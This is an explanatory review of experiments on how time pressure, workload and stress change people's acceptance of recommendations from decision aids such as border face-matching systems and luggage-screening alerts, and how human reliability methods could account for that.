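# Time pressure, workload and reliance on algorithmic recommendations, and how human reliability methods should count them

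## What it means to accept a recommendation without checking it

A decision aid is any system, from a simple detector to an AI model, that recommends an answer or an action to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors, baggage screeners and border guards use such aids. They can accept a recommendation as it stands, or they can first check it by looking at the evidence themselves, which takes time and attention. Psychologists study how people make that choice when they are hurried, busy or under stress. Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents have a similar interest, and want to measure how much more often people err when time is short.

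Passport control is a simple example of this choice. Software compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph and shows the result to an officer, who can overrule it. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* describes face recognition at borders as working under human operators in this way. The officer has about a minute. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, and comparing faces is only part of the job. Under the Entry/Exit System, which now registers non-EU visitors, the guard also checks the traveller's details, asks questions and records the entry, according to the European Union's leaflet *Border Check Process* (2025). Registering one traveller takes 70 seconds on average, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU border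 system replaces passport stamps with biometrics* (2026). When the system went fully live in April 2026, airlines and airports reported waits of two to three hours, and Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports* quotes a passenger at Milan who found two officers and one biometric machine.

An officer who sees "same person" on the screen can compare the photograph with the face or simply wave the traveller on. Both usually lead to the same decision, so the decision alone does not show whether the officer checked. A wrong decision does not show it either, because officers who check also make mistakes. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with the live bearers of ID cards, and the officers accepted 14 per cent of the fraudulent photographs. In *Error Rates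 in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, officers who review about 60 lists of candidate faces from such software in a working day did no better than untrained students, who erred on more than half of the lists. A shortage of time can therefore do harm by leading people to skip the check or to check badly. To tell which happened, researchers have to record the checking itself. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises one experiment that did so, in which people who answered medical questions with access to an AI model looked up facts less often and performed worse.

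### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

*Advice reliability* is the share of cases in which the aid's recommendation is correct. *Reliance* is the degree to which a person's final decisions follow the recommendations, whether right or wrong. Each recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
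|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Correct decision | Wrongful rejection |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance, if the person could have caught the error | Error caught |

*Wrongful rejection* means overruling a correct recommendation; most papers call it under-reliance. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong recommendation that the person could have caught. Many papers call this automation bias, following the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes their definition, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. In effect, the absence of a warning is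 also a recommendation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no alert software.

The rate at which people agree with an aid does not by itself show whether they rely on it too much. Suppose three officers use a face recognition system that is right for 92 travellers out of 100.

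| Officer | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement with the system | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 92 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| Catches every error | 92 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 92% | 0 |
| Rejects only good advice | 84 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 92% | 16 |

The last two officers agree with the system equally often, yet one makes no errors and the other makes 16. A good aid should produce high agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on this subject and found that eight reported the rate of agreement and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing the advice. They point out that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

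A single figure for advice reliability can mislead. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, gave people blocks of 40 pairs of faces with three impostors in each block. An aid that answered "same person" every time would be 92.5 per cent reliable on those blocks but would miss every impostor. Where one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, an analyst needs a separate reliability figure for each kind of case.

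The definition is hard to apply because nobody can directly observe whether a person *could* have caught an error. To get around this, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review asked people for an answer before showing them the advice. If someone first gives the right answer and then switches to a wrong recommendation, the advice caused the error. If their first answer was already wrong and matched the advice, the advice changed nothing. Ten of the 22 experiments count both cases as over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, and another ten count only the switch away from a right answer.

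Measured rates depend heavily on which cases are counted. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with AI help, wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7 per cent of the cases in which they had started out right, and they missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to gain from right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in only 40.0 per cent of trials, or 37.7 per cent when it came with explanations. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but part of the gap arises because the 1.7 per cent figure excludes every case in which people started out wrong.

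Asking participants for a first answer also has a drawback, because it makes them look at the evidence before the recommendation appears. Such an experiment can show whether advice changed people's minds, but not whether they would have skipped the check if they had not been asked for a first answer, which is the main question about the officer at the desk.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose the system is right for 92 travellers in 100 and the officer, working alone, is right for 80, which is about how accurate ordinary people are in laboratory tests with unfamiliar faces. If their mistakes are independent, the system is right and the officer wrong in about 18 cases, and the reverse happens in about 6. So when they disagree, the system is right about three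 times out of four. An officer with no other information does better to follow the system, even though this will sometimes let an impostor through.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and over-reliance as doing so more often than a perfectly rational person with the same information would. They also distinguish the loss caused by following advice too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Time pressure may well worsen the second, and a bare count of errors mixes the two. For estimating risk, counting each wrong recommendation a person accepts is still more practical, because a missed impostor is a miss even if accepting the recommendation was reasonable. But that count does not measure the officer's judgement.

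### Time pressure, workload and stress

People say that someone is "under pressure" when they mean any of several conditions, and experimenters produce each of them differently.

*Time pressure* means having less time than the task requires when done with normal care. The simplest way to create it is to set a deadline for each response. Another is to show the material briefly. Hua and colleagues showed each pair of faces for 10, 5 or 2 seconds, then gave people unlimited time to answer. A third way, which comes closest to a real queue, is to limit the time for a whole batch. Fysh and Bindemann displayed a speed gauge with a green and a red zone, beside a row of small figures representing the queue. Participants had an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair, and could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time later.

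Removing material from view and setting a deadline limit checking in different ways. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the faces disappeared before the recommendation appeared, so participants could not look at them again. Under a deadline, people can look again, but doing so uses some of their limited time.

A time limit creates pressure only if it is shorter than the time people would otherwise take. Hua and colleagues note that people take five or six seconds to compare a pair of faces when there is no limit, so a ten-second limit doesn't constrain the average participant. Fysh and Bindemann found that response times were much the same with 10, 8 or 6 seconds available and fell only at 4 and 2. Many "low time pressure" conditions therefore impose no time pressure. Tiredness and habit can also be mistaken for effects of time pressure. In the same experiment, accuracy on impostors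 dropped from 74 per cent in the first block to 53 per cent in the last. The experimenters could separate this drop from the effect of the deadlines because each block had a single time target, and some participants took the blocks in order from 10 seconds down to 2 while others took them in reverse.

*Workload* is how much of a person's attention their current tasks take up. *Multitasking*, or doing two or more tasks in the same period, can raise it, but so can a single hard task. Laboratory studies usually raise workload by adding a second task. In *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, for example, participants did a tracking task alone and then did it while monitoring a system. Ways of measuring workload vary more. *The challenges of entering the metaverse* lists three: task performance, bodily signals, and people's own ratings.

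The most common rating scale for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people score mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. Researchers often average the six scores. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* prints a version in which the temporal demand question asks how "hurried or rushed" the pace was, and the frustration question asks, among other things, how stressed people felt. The average therefore combines workload with time pressure and stress. If a study reports only the average, readers cannot tell which of them went up.

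*Stress* is the bodily and emotional response to threat or demand, and it can occur without a deadline. The standard laboratory method for causing it is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes the test as a source of social-evaluative threat, the fear of being judged. Participants prepare for five minutes, then speak for five and do mental arithmetic for five in front of a committee that shows no reaction. Experimenters then measure cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva. *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry* reports that about 80 per cent of adults show a stress response.

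The control version of the test keeps the timing but removes the audience. *Underlying mechanisms in the relationship between stress and alcohol consumption* describes a version in which participants talk about their last holiday and count forwards. Both groups spend the same number of minutes on the same kinds of task, so the difference between them comes from the threat rather than the timing. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* reports that only about a quarter of studies using this test found a significant correlation between cortisol and felt stress, so saliva samples and questionnaires may identify different people as stressed.

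Staff at the Milan border post would have had too little time per traveller while managing both a machine and a crowd, and dealing with passengers about to miss their flights.

### Error probabilities and multipliers

A *human error probability* is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions, say 1 in 100 for misreading a gauge. Engineers need these estimates because a nuclear plant's safety calculation has to cover its operators as well as its equipment. Nobody has counted errors for every task under every condition, so analysts start from a rate for a general kind of task and adjust it for conditions such as hurry, noise and fatigue, which they call *performance shaping factors*. Each factor has a *multiplier* that is applied to the error rate. For illustration, if the basic rate is 0.01 and the multipliers are 10 for a shortage of time and 2 for stress,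 the estimate is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2, or one failure in five. SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory wrote for the US nuclear regulator, and HEART, a British method from the 1980s that calls harmful factors *error producing conditions*, both work broadly like this.

Multiplying separate factors assumes that time pressure raises the error rate by the same proportion whatever the other conditions are. When people use decision aids, there may instead be an *interaction*, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Take the officer who is right about 80 travellers in 100 when working alone, and suppose that a long queue makes this officer stop comparing faces and accept whatever the screen shows. Errors per 100 travellers then fall from 20 to 8 if the system is right 92 times in 100, but rise to 40 if it is right only 60 times in 100. The *break-even reliability* is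 the advice reliability at which less checking neither raises nor lowers the total error rate, which in this simplified case is 80 per cent.

Analysts can keep using one multiplier for time if a shortage of time has the same effect on error whatever the quality of the advice. If the effect depends on the advice, they need to know how often the aid is right before they can choose the multiplier, or even say whether it should be above or below 1.

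## Why less time might lead people to accept or to ignore advice

Whether time pressure raises or lowers errors with a decision aid depends on how hurried people treat its recommendations. Researchers have offered three reasons why people might accept more of them: checking takes too much time or effort, people settle for less evidence, or another task takes their attention. But people might also accept fewer, since they need time to read advice and judge whether it is any good.

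### Checking costs time and effort

Checking the aid's advice takes time and effort but catches some of its mistakes. When a queue builds up, each second matters more, so fewer checks are worth making.

Suppose the border officer's six-second comparison of the faces catches half of the system's errors. If the system is wrong for 8 travellers in 100, each comparison has a 4 per cent chance of catching an error. To an officer who would spend 300 seconds to prevent one error, each comparison is worth 12 seconds, twice the time it takes. If a long queue makes each second three times as valuable, the comparison uses the equivalent of 18 seconds, and the officer does better to skip it. With a system that is wrong for 30 travellers in 100, the comparison is worth 45 seconds, so the officer should keep checking despite the queue. With one that is wrong for 2 in 100, it is worth 3 seconds, so the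 officer wouldn't check even without a queue. On this account, time pressure changes behaviour most when people believe the aid is accurate enough that checking is only just worthwhile.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets out a formal version, in which a worker either does a task alone or hands it to an AI model and decides how deeply to check the result. The expected cost of handing it over is

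C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p) × φ(s) × C_w

where C_a is the cost of using the AI, C_v(s) the cost of checking to depth s, p the advice reliability, φ(s) the chance that a check of that depth reveals an error, and C_w the cost of doing the task oneself. The last term is there because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. A hurried person therefore has two reasons not to look: the check takes time, and so does whatever it turns up. In this model the worker's best choice can also jump suddenly as conditions change, so a slightly longer queue might end checking altogether for some people and make no difference to others.

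Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought overreliance was a choice, whereas other researchers had put it down to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. They pointed out that people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss. To test the idea, they asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. These results suggest that people consider how much effort checking takes. But the experiments varied difficulty and pay rather than time, so they did not show that a deadline has the same effect as making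 advice harder to check.

A person with little time can check some of the evidence rather than all or none of it. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* describes an experiment in which the model that best fitted people's choices used all four cues without time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure, dropping the less informative ones. A recommendation is also a cue, and usually a quick one to read, so a hurried person might use a good aid's recommendation and skip some of the other evidence, but ignore a poor aid's recommendation.

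### Settling for less evidence

In evidence accumulation models, a person gathers evidence until the total reaches a threshold, then answers. Someone comparing two faces, for example, picks up some evidence for "same person" and some for "different people". In the *drift diffusion model*, a common version, a single total moves between two thresholds, one for each answer. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which applies these models to traffic, defines the *drift* as the average speed and direction of that movement. The *starting point* is where the total stands before any evidence comes in, and it is closer to one threshold if the person already favours that answer.

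Advice could move the starting point towards the recommended answer, so the person needs less evidence to accept it, or it could change the drift, so evidence for that answer builds up faster. Modellers usually represent a deadline as a lower threshold, because people who must answer soon settle for less evidence.

The mathematics shows why it matters which of these happens. Suppose the thresholds lie at a distance b on either side of zero, the total starts at x, and it drifts towards the correct answer at speed v, with random noise whose variance is 1 per unit of time. The chance of a correct answer is then

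(1 − e^(−2v(b + x))) / (1 − e^(−4vb))

The table gives results for v = 1, with a threshold of 1 for ample time and 0.5 for a deadline. Advice shifts either the starting point or the drift by 0.3 toward the recommendation. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Share of correct answers | No advice | Right advice moves the start | Wrong advice moves the start | Right advice changes the drift | Wrong advice changes the drift |
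|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 88% | 94% | 77% | 93% | 80% |
| Deadline | 73% | 92% | 38% | 79% | 67% |

If advice gives one answer a head start, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points with ample time and by 35 under the deadline, because the head start then covers more of the distance to the threshold. Correct advice still protects people almost completely. If advice changes the drift instead, the deadline makes people worse at the task but gives the advice no extra weight. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 8 points with ample time and by 6 under the deadline.

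One experiment supports a change in drift. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. For half of the decisions, people had an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. They were right in 94 per cent of cases when the aid was right and in 73 per cent when it was wrong. The model that fitted their answers and response times had separate totals for "conflict" and "no conflict", and advice worked mainly by slowing the growth of the total for the answer it contradicted. Slowing one total does not raise the other, so people still had to look at the aircraft before they could respond.

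However, these participants had good reason to look. They earned a bonus, and the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times that for an ordinary mistake. They had eight seconds for each decision and failed to answer in only 0.17 per cent of trials, so the limit put little pressure on them. People with a real deadline and no such penalty might well use advice differently.

Time pressure can make evidence build up faster as well as lower the threshold. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found both effects when people chose between uncertain options. The source of the advice can matter too. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether they agreed with advice about fractures in X-ray images. They agreed about equally often whether they thought the advice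 came from an algorithm or from humans, but they took about 90 milliseconds longer when they thought it came from an algorithm. In the model, this delay was due to a higher threshold. If people are more cautious with an algorithm to begin with, a deadline could reduce their caution more.

### Attention taken by another task

People can also fail to check without deciding that checking takes too much time or effort. Someone typing a message isn't watching the alarm panel. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) describes a simulation in which one person both flew a scout helicopter and typed commands to four other helicopters. Unless the autopilot was on, the scout coasted to a stop whenever the pilot turned to the keyboard.

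If limited attention is the cause, a second task should reduce checking even when there is no deadline. The harm should be greatest when the aid misses a problem and gives no alert, because nothing then prompts the person to check. Extra pay for accuracy should bring back checks that people had skipped as not worth the time or effort, but it should help much less when someone has no attention to spare.

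Rare checks don't prove that attention is failing, though. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) repeats the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that judging whether people rely too much on an automated system requires first working out how often they should check it. If the aid is reliable and other work is urgent, they may be right to check it only rarely.

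### Why people may leave an aid unused

Kirlik mainly wanted to know why his pilots did not use the autopilot as its designers had intended. The autopilot flew at no more than 75 per cent of the top manual speed and burned more fuel, so the designers expected pilots to use it only while typing. Of the five people who flew alone, two left it on almost all the time, one almost never used it, and two switched it on and off without regard to the typing.

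Setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15. Some commands were also urgent, and a pilot who set the autopilot first risked losing a helicopter. Kirlik worked out the best policy for different conditions, counting one point for each second flown on autopilot. If the pilot earns 1.4 points a second by hand and messages can wait, the designers' plan is best when the autopilot takes one second to set, and it earns 1.3 points a second on average. If setting it takes more than seven seconds, the best policy is never to use it, which earns 1.1. If the pilot loses five points for each second a message is delayed, the designers' plan is best only when setting the autopilot takes a second or less.

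Kirlik's calculation shows that a sensible person may leave a sound aid alone because using it takes too long. It cannot prove that these five pilots chose well, because Kirlik could not measure the consequences of a delayed message. An autopilot does a task rather than giving advice, but advice also takes time to use. People have to find it, read it and decide whether to believe it, which takes a moment if the advice is "same person" and much longer if it is a page of reasons.

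In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, clinicians answered questions unaided and with no time limit, then again with a search tool for the medical literature. The tool raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure and by 10.3 points under high time pressure. This is an extreme case, because a search tool supplies articles rather than recommendations, and the clinicians had to read them to benefit. But Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* that people were also more likely to follow direct suggestions when they had longer to make their final decision.

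Time pressure should therefore make people accept more of the advice they can take in at a glance and use less of the advice they have to study.

### Weaker judgement without the aid

Deadlines make people's own answers worse, so people may accept more advice under a deadline without checking it less. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a pair of faces for 0.2 seconds judged about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, against nearly 90 per cent with two seconds or no limit. People who are less sure of their own answer have good reason to defer to a good aid.

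Suppose an officer compares every pair of faces and takes the system's answer only when unsure. With enough time, the officer is sure about 60 travellers in 100, and right about all of them, but unsure about the other 40. In a hurry, the officer is sure about only 30. If the system is wrong about 8 travellers in 100, and its errors fall evenly on easy and hard faces, the officer accepts about 3 of those 8 errors with enough time and between 5 and 6 in a hurry. The hurried officer accepts nearly twice as much wrong advice, despite still comparing every pair of faces.

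It isn't clear that this is overreliance, since the officer could have caught some of these errors only with more time. The extra errors still count in a risk analysis, but the remedy is different. Allowing more seconds per traveller would help, while telling the officer to check more would achieve nothing.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, argued that people's use of an aid depends on the gap between its reliability and their own. A deadline shifts that gap in the aid's favour if it makes the person less reliable but doesn't affect the aid. People who are more reliable than the aid, as in the luggage-screening experiment in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, have little reason to rely on it even when hurried. In a first experiment with an easier set of faces, Hua and colleagues found no statistically significant effects,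 perhaps because people did so well unaided that the system could add little.

### What researchers would have to measure

Agreement with the aid can rise for any of these reasons, so experimenters need other measurements to tell the reasons apart. The most useful are where people look or which evidence they open, how long they take to respond, and how often they accept right and wrong advice, measured separately.

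| If hurried people... | Looking at the evidence | Response time | Acceptance of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| skip checks that cost too much | Some cases get no look at all, even when time remains | Very short on those cases | Near 100% on those cases, right or wrong |
| settle for less evidence | They look, but stop sooner | Shorter on most cases | Wrong advice gains much more than right advice, if the advice moves the starting point |
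| attend to another task | Looks become rarer as that task gets harder, with or without a deadline | Uneven, with long gaps | They miss more of the problems about which the aid is silent |
| are less sure of their own answers | They look for as long as the deadline allows | Close to the limit | Rises mainly on cases that they find hard |
| leave the aid unused | They look at the evidence and not at the advice | Similar to working without the aid | Right and wrong advice both lose |

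No single measure is enough to establish overreliance. In the quality-control experiment, for instance, people agreed faster with the AI's correct "no fault" verdicts when the system could highlight faults. That might have been a sign of high trust, but the experimenters found little other evidence of overreliance.

Acceptance rates are more informative when researchers separate a person's tendency to accept advice, whatever its quality, from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this using *signal detection theory*, a statistical method, and makes much the same division as Guo and colleagues. People who stop checking should have a stronger tendency to accept advice, and people who check badly should be less able to tell right advice from wrong.

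Experimenters can also test how much a deadline weakens people's own judgement by giving them matching cases under the same deadline without the aid. Strickland and colleagues included unaided blocks with matched pairs of aircraft, but they did not vary the time limit. Unaided blocks avoid the drawback of asking people for a first answer before each recommendation.

### A small direct test

In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, van Rossum (2025) varied time pressure and the reliability of advice in one experiment. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with either enough time or too little, and received advice that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Some believed the advice came from an AI, others from a human. Van Rossum then fitted a drift diffusion model to the answers and response times.

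Advice acted mainly on the starting point, unlike in the experiment with aircraft. People leaned more strongly towards agreeing when the advice was better and when they were short of time, as one would expect if hurried people give a recommendation a head start. However, part of the effect of time pressure may come from how modellers describe the starting point. They often express it as a share of the distance between the thresholds, so an unchanged head start looks bigger when the threshold falls.

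The effect of time pressure depended on whether the advice came from an AI or a person. With enough time, people leaned towards disagreeing with the AI that was right 60 per cent of the time, and time pressure reduced this aversion. But it did not make people rely more on the AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

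The thesis used an abstract task and split only 74 people between two sources, which left few in each group, so these differences need a larger test. If they are real, time pressure made people less wary of a poor AI but did not make them follow a better one more closely.

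## Deadline experiments with detection and screening aids

Van Rossum's participants judged abstract patterns. In most other experiments on deadlines and decision aids, people do tasks closer to real work, such as searching drone images for a target, searching X-rayed bags for a knife, or choosing a vehicle for a mission. The experimenters test whether hurried people accept more of the aid's recommendations, and whether they then make more or fewer mistakes.

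### Looking for targets from a drone

The main evidence that deadlines increase reliance comes from a series of papers by Stephen Rice and colleagues, including *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people had a highly reliable aid. Those with enough time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Those under time pressure tended to accept them and did as well as the aid or better.

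A person can do better than the aid alone only by overruling some of its mistakes, so any hurried people who did better were still checking it at least some of the time.

People can do worse than a good aid by ignoring it only occasionally. Suppose the aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 times in 100, the person alone would be right 85 times, and their mistakes are independent. The two disagree in 18 or 19 cases, and the aid is right in about 14 of those. If the person insists on their own answer in one disagreement out of three, they are right about 92 times. If a deadline lowers the person's unaided score to 75 but also leads them to insist in only one disagreement out of ten, they are right 93 times. With an aid that is right 60 times in 100, the same two changes lower their score from about 68 to under 62.

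In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied both the deadline and the quality of the aid while participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task. Participants under time pressure depended more on the aid than those who had time to evaluate its recommendations. This greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when reliability was low.

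Greater dependence probably explains only part of the loss with the poor aid, since hurried people may also have searched the pictures less well.

Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might stop people from depending too little on very reliable systems. An employer who tried this would need to be sure that the aid was very reliable and would stay so, because the same pressure does harm once the aid is poor. Time pressure would also remove much of the reason for having a person make the decision.

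People who get used to accepting an aid's advice under a deadline can keep doing so after the deadline is removed. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students looked for targets over two sessions with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Some had a deadline in both sessions, some in neither, and the rest in only the first or only the second. Students who had a deadline in the first session did equally well in the second with or without one. They had found that accepting the aid's answer worked well, and they kept accepting it when they had more time to overrule it.

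Learning to accept the aid's advice unchecked was sensible when the aid was 95 per cent reliable, but it could become dangerous if the aid later got worse, for instance because the pictures changed. The time a person has today may also not explain how they treat advice, because someone trained on busy shifts may accept recommendations unchecked on a quiet one.

*Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012) attributes the gain to consistency. People who occasionally overrule a good aid without being able to tell when it is wrong add mistakes of their own. Always accepting the advice prevents these mistakes, even if the person has learned nothing new about the pictures.

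The gain also depends on task difficulty. Tunstall and Rice varied time pressure and search difficulty, and found that time pressure helped less when the target was easy to find. Tunstall, Rice and colleagues (2014) came to a similar conclusion in *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*. For the same reason, the aid in Hua and colleagues' experiment may have had little to add on the easier set of faces.

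These results come from overlapping groups of authors, so it matters whether researchers elsewhere could reproduce them.

### Luggage screening with an 85 per cent reliable aid

Tobias Rieger, Lydia Heilmann and Dietrich Manzey looked for the same gain in luggage screening and did not find it. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 novices judged whether X-ray images of bags contained a gun or a knife. Half the bags did. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. Everyone judged 120 bags with an aid and 120 without, and answers not given in time counted as "no threat".

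Before each bag appeared, a red circle on the screen meant "threat" and a green one meant "no threat". A coloured frame and a short text repeated the recommendation during the search. The aid was right for 85 per cent of the bags. In each block of 60 bags it raised eight false alarms and missed one threat, because the experimenters wanted it to resemble real safety systems, which are biased towards false alarms over misses. A red signal was therefore right 29 times out of 37 (78 per cent), and a green one 22 times out of 23 (96 per cent).

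The experiment also measured how much of each bag people checked. The image of each bag appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then went grey. People used the mouse to move a window, covering about 6 per cent of the image, over the parts they wanted to see.

Overall accuracy was 90.4 per cent with ten seconds and 83.7 per cent with five. Accuracy can also be calculated separately for bags with and without a threat from the published averages. The figures for people in this table combine bags judged with and without the aid.

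| | Threats missed | Harmless bags called a threat | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with ten seconds | 5.7% | 13.5% | 90.4% |
| People with five seconds | 15.1% | 17.5% | 83.7% |
| The aid alone | 3.3% | 26.7% | 85.0% |

The shorter limit raised the total error rate by a factor of 1.7, the rate of missed weapons by 2.6 and the rate of false alarms by 1.3. A risk analyst would treat these factors as multipliers, and would need a larger one to estimate missed weapons alone than to estimate all errors.

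Part of the increase in missed threats comes from the scoring rule, which counted running out of time on a bag with a knife in it as missing the knife. One person in the five-second group never pressed the "no threat" key and always let the clock run out instead. At a real checkpoint, a bag that nobody has judged doesn't usually go through as safe.

The deadline and the aid did not interact on any measure. The deadline reduced accuracy about as much with the aid as without it, and nothing else suggested that people relied on the aid more when hurried.

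The aid made people slightly less accurate, with 86.3 per cent correct against 88.3 per cent without it. The whole loss came from harmless bags, where accuracy fell from about 87 to about 83 per cent. With the aid, people still judged about 25 of the 30 harmless bags in each block correctly. The aid had cleared only 22 of them, so people must have overruled at least about three of its eight false alarms.

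### How hurried people searched the bags

The mouse records show that the five-second group mostly did check the images, but more hastily, uncovering 14.7 per cent of the image per second against 11.3 per cent in the ten-second group. When a bag contained a threat, they looked at about as much of the image as people with more time but missed more threats. They stopped searching harmless bags sooner.

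The aid also led people to stop searching harmless bags sooner, by about the same amount under both time limits. The aid and the deadline therefore each reduced checking, but the deadline did not make people substitute the aid's answer for their own search.

Hurried people did use another cue, the threat's usual location. In 70 per cent of the bags with a threat, the gun or knife was in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the threat was in that quarter, while with ten seconds they found threats equally well wherever they were. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey took this as a sign that time pressure makes people rely more on heuristics, or rules of thumb, when they search.

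That does not necessarily mean that people decided to trust the location more than the aid. Someone who always starts with the likeliest corner will find everything given enough time, but will find mainly what was in that corner if they have to stop halfway. The aid only told people whether to expect a threat somewhere in the bag, which did not help them decide where to spend five seconds.

### Why the deadline and the aid might not have interacted

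Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey offered several explanations for why their result differed from those of Rice's group. The earlier experiments used much harsher deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The aid in the luggage experiment was only moderately reliable. The task was also not very hard, so people did better without the aid and had good reason not to follow it too closely.

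The response times give some support to the explanation about deadlines. People with ten seconds took about 3.1 seconds on average when there was a threat and about 6.5 seconds when there wasn't. A five-second limit therefore left enough time to find a typical threat but cut short the search of a typical harmless bag. The limit more than doubled the rate of missed threats, but it still left people time to look and form their own opinion, which a limit of a second or two might not.

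A single limit for everyone also puts more pressure on slow people than on fast ones. In the luggage experiment, a quick searcher may hardly have noticed the five-second limit. According to *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, some experimenters avoid this problem by basing each person's limit on how long that person takes without one.

The explanation that people were right to keep their distance from the aid fits the ten-second group, who were more accurate than the aid. It doesn't fit the five-second group, who were slightly less accurate than the aid and missed more than four times as many threats. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have missed three or four fewer threats in each block of 60 bags, at the price of about three more false alarms. Only someone who thought a false alarm clearly worse than a missed weapon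 would turn that down. (At an airport, where hardly any bag contains a weapon, the extra false alarms would vastly outnumber the extra weapons found, so the comparison holds only for the experiment.)

The participants couldn't easily have known that the aid had become better than they were. The experimenters told them that it might make either kind of mistake, and showed them only their own total score after each block. Perhaps this is why hurried people did not turn to the aid.

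The experimenters excluded three people from the five-second group, and none from the ten-second group, because in the second half those three either never answered or uncovered nothing before deciding. Someone who decides without looking at the bag is either guessing or accepting the advice unchecked. If any of the three had the aid in that half, the analysis left out some of the clearest cases of unchecked reliance, which made greater reliance harder to detect.

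The other problem is that the aid missed few threats. Each person saw only two bags on which it wrongly showed green, both near the end of a block, which makes 90 cases in the whole experiment. The published results don't separate these from the other bags with a threat. The most important question for an airport is whether a deadline makes people wave through a weapon that the aid has missed, and 90 cases from 45 people are too few to answer this. The groups of 24 and 21 people are also too small to rule out a modest interaction of any kind. The experiment is good evidence that a five-second limit does not produce a large shift towards an alarm-prone aid, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

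### A better aid, and advice that comes later

Another pair of experiments fits the explanation based on moderate reliability less well. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) also used luggage screening, with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray. Every participant worked under both limits. Some had no aid, some had a highly reliable one, and others had one of low reliability.

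In one experiment, people with an aid saw its recommendation before they inspected the bag, and the shorter time limit worsened performance with or without the aid. In the other, people with an aid saw the recommendation after inspecting the bag but before deciding, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for people without an aid.

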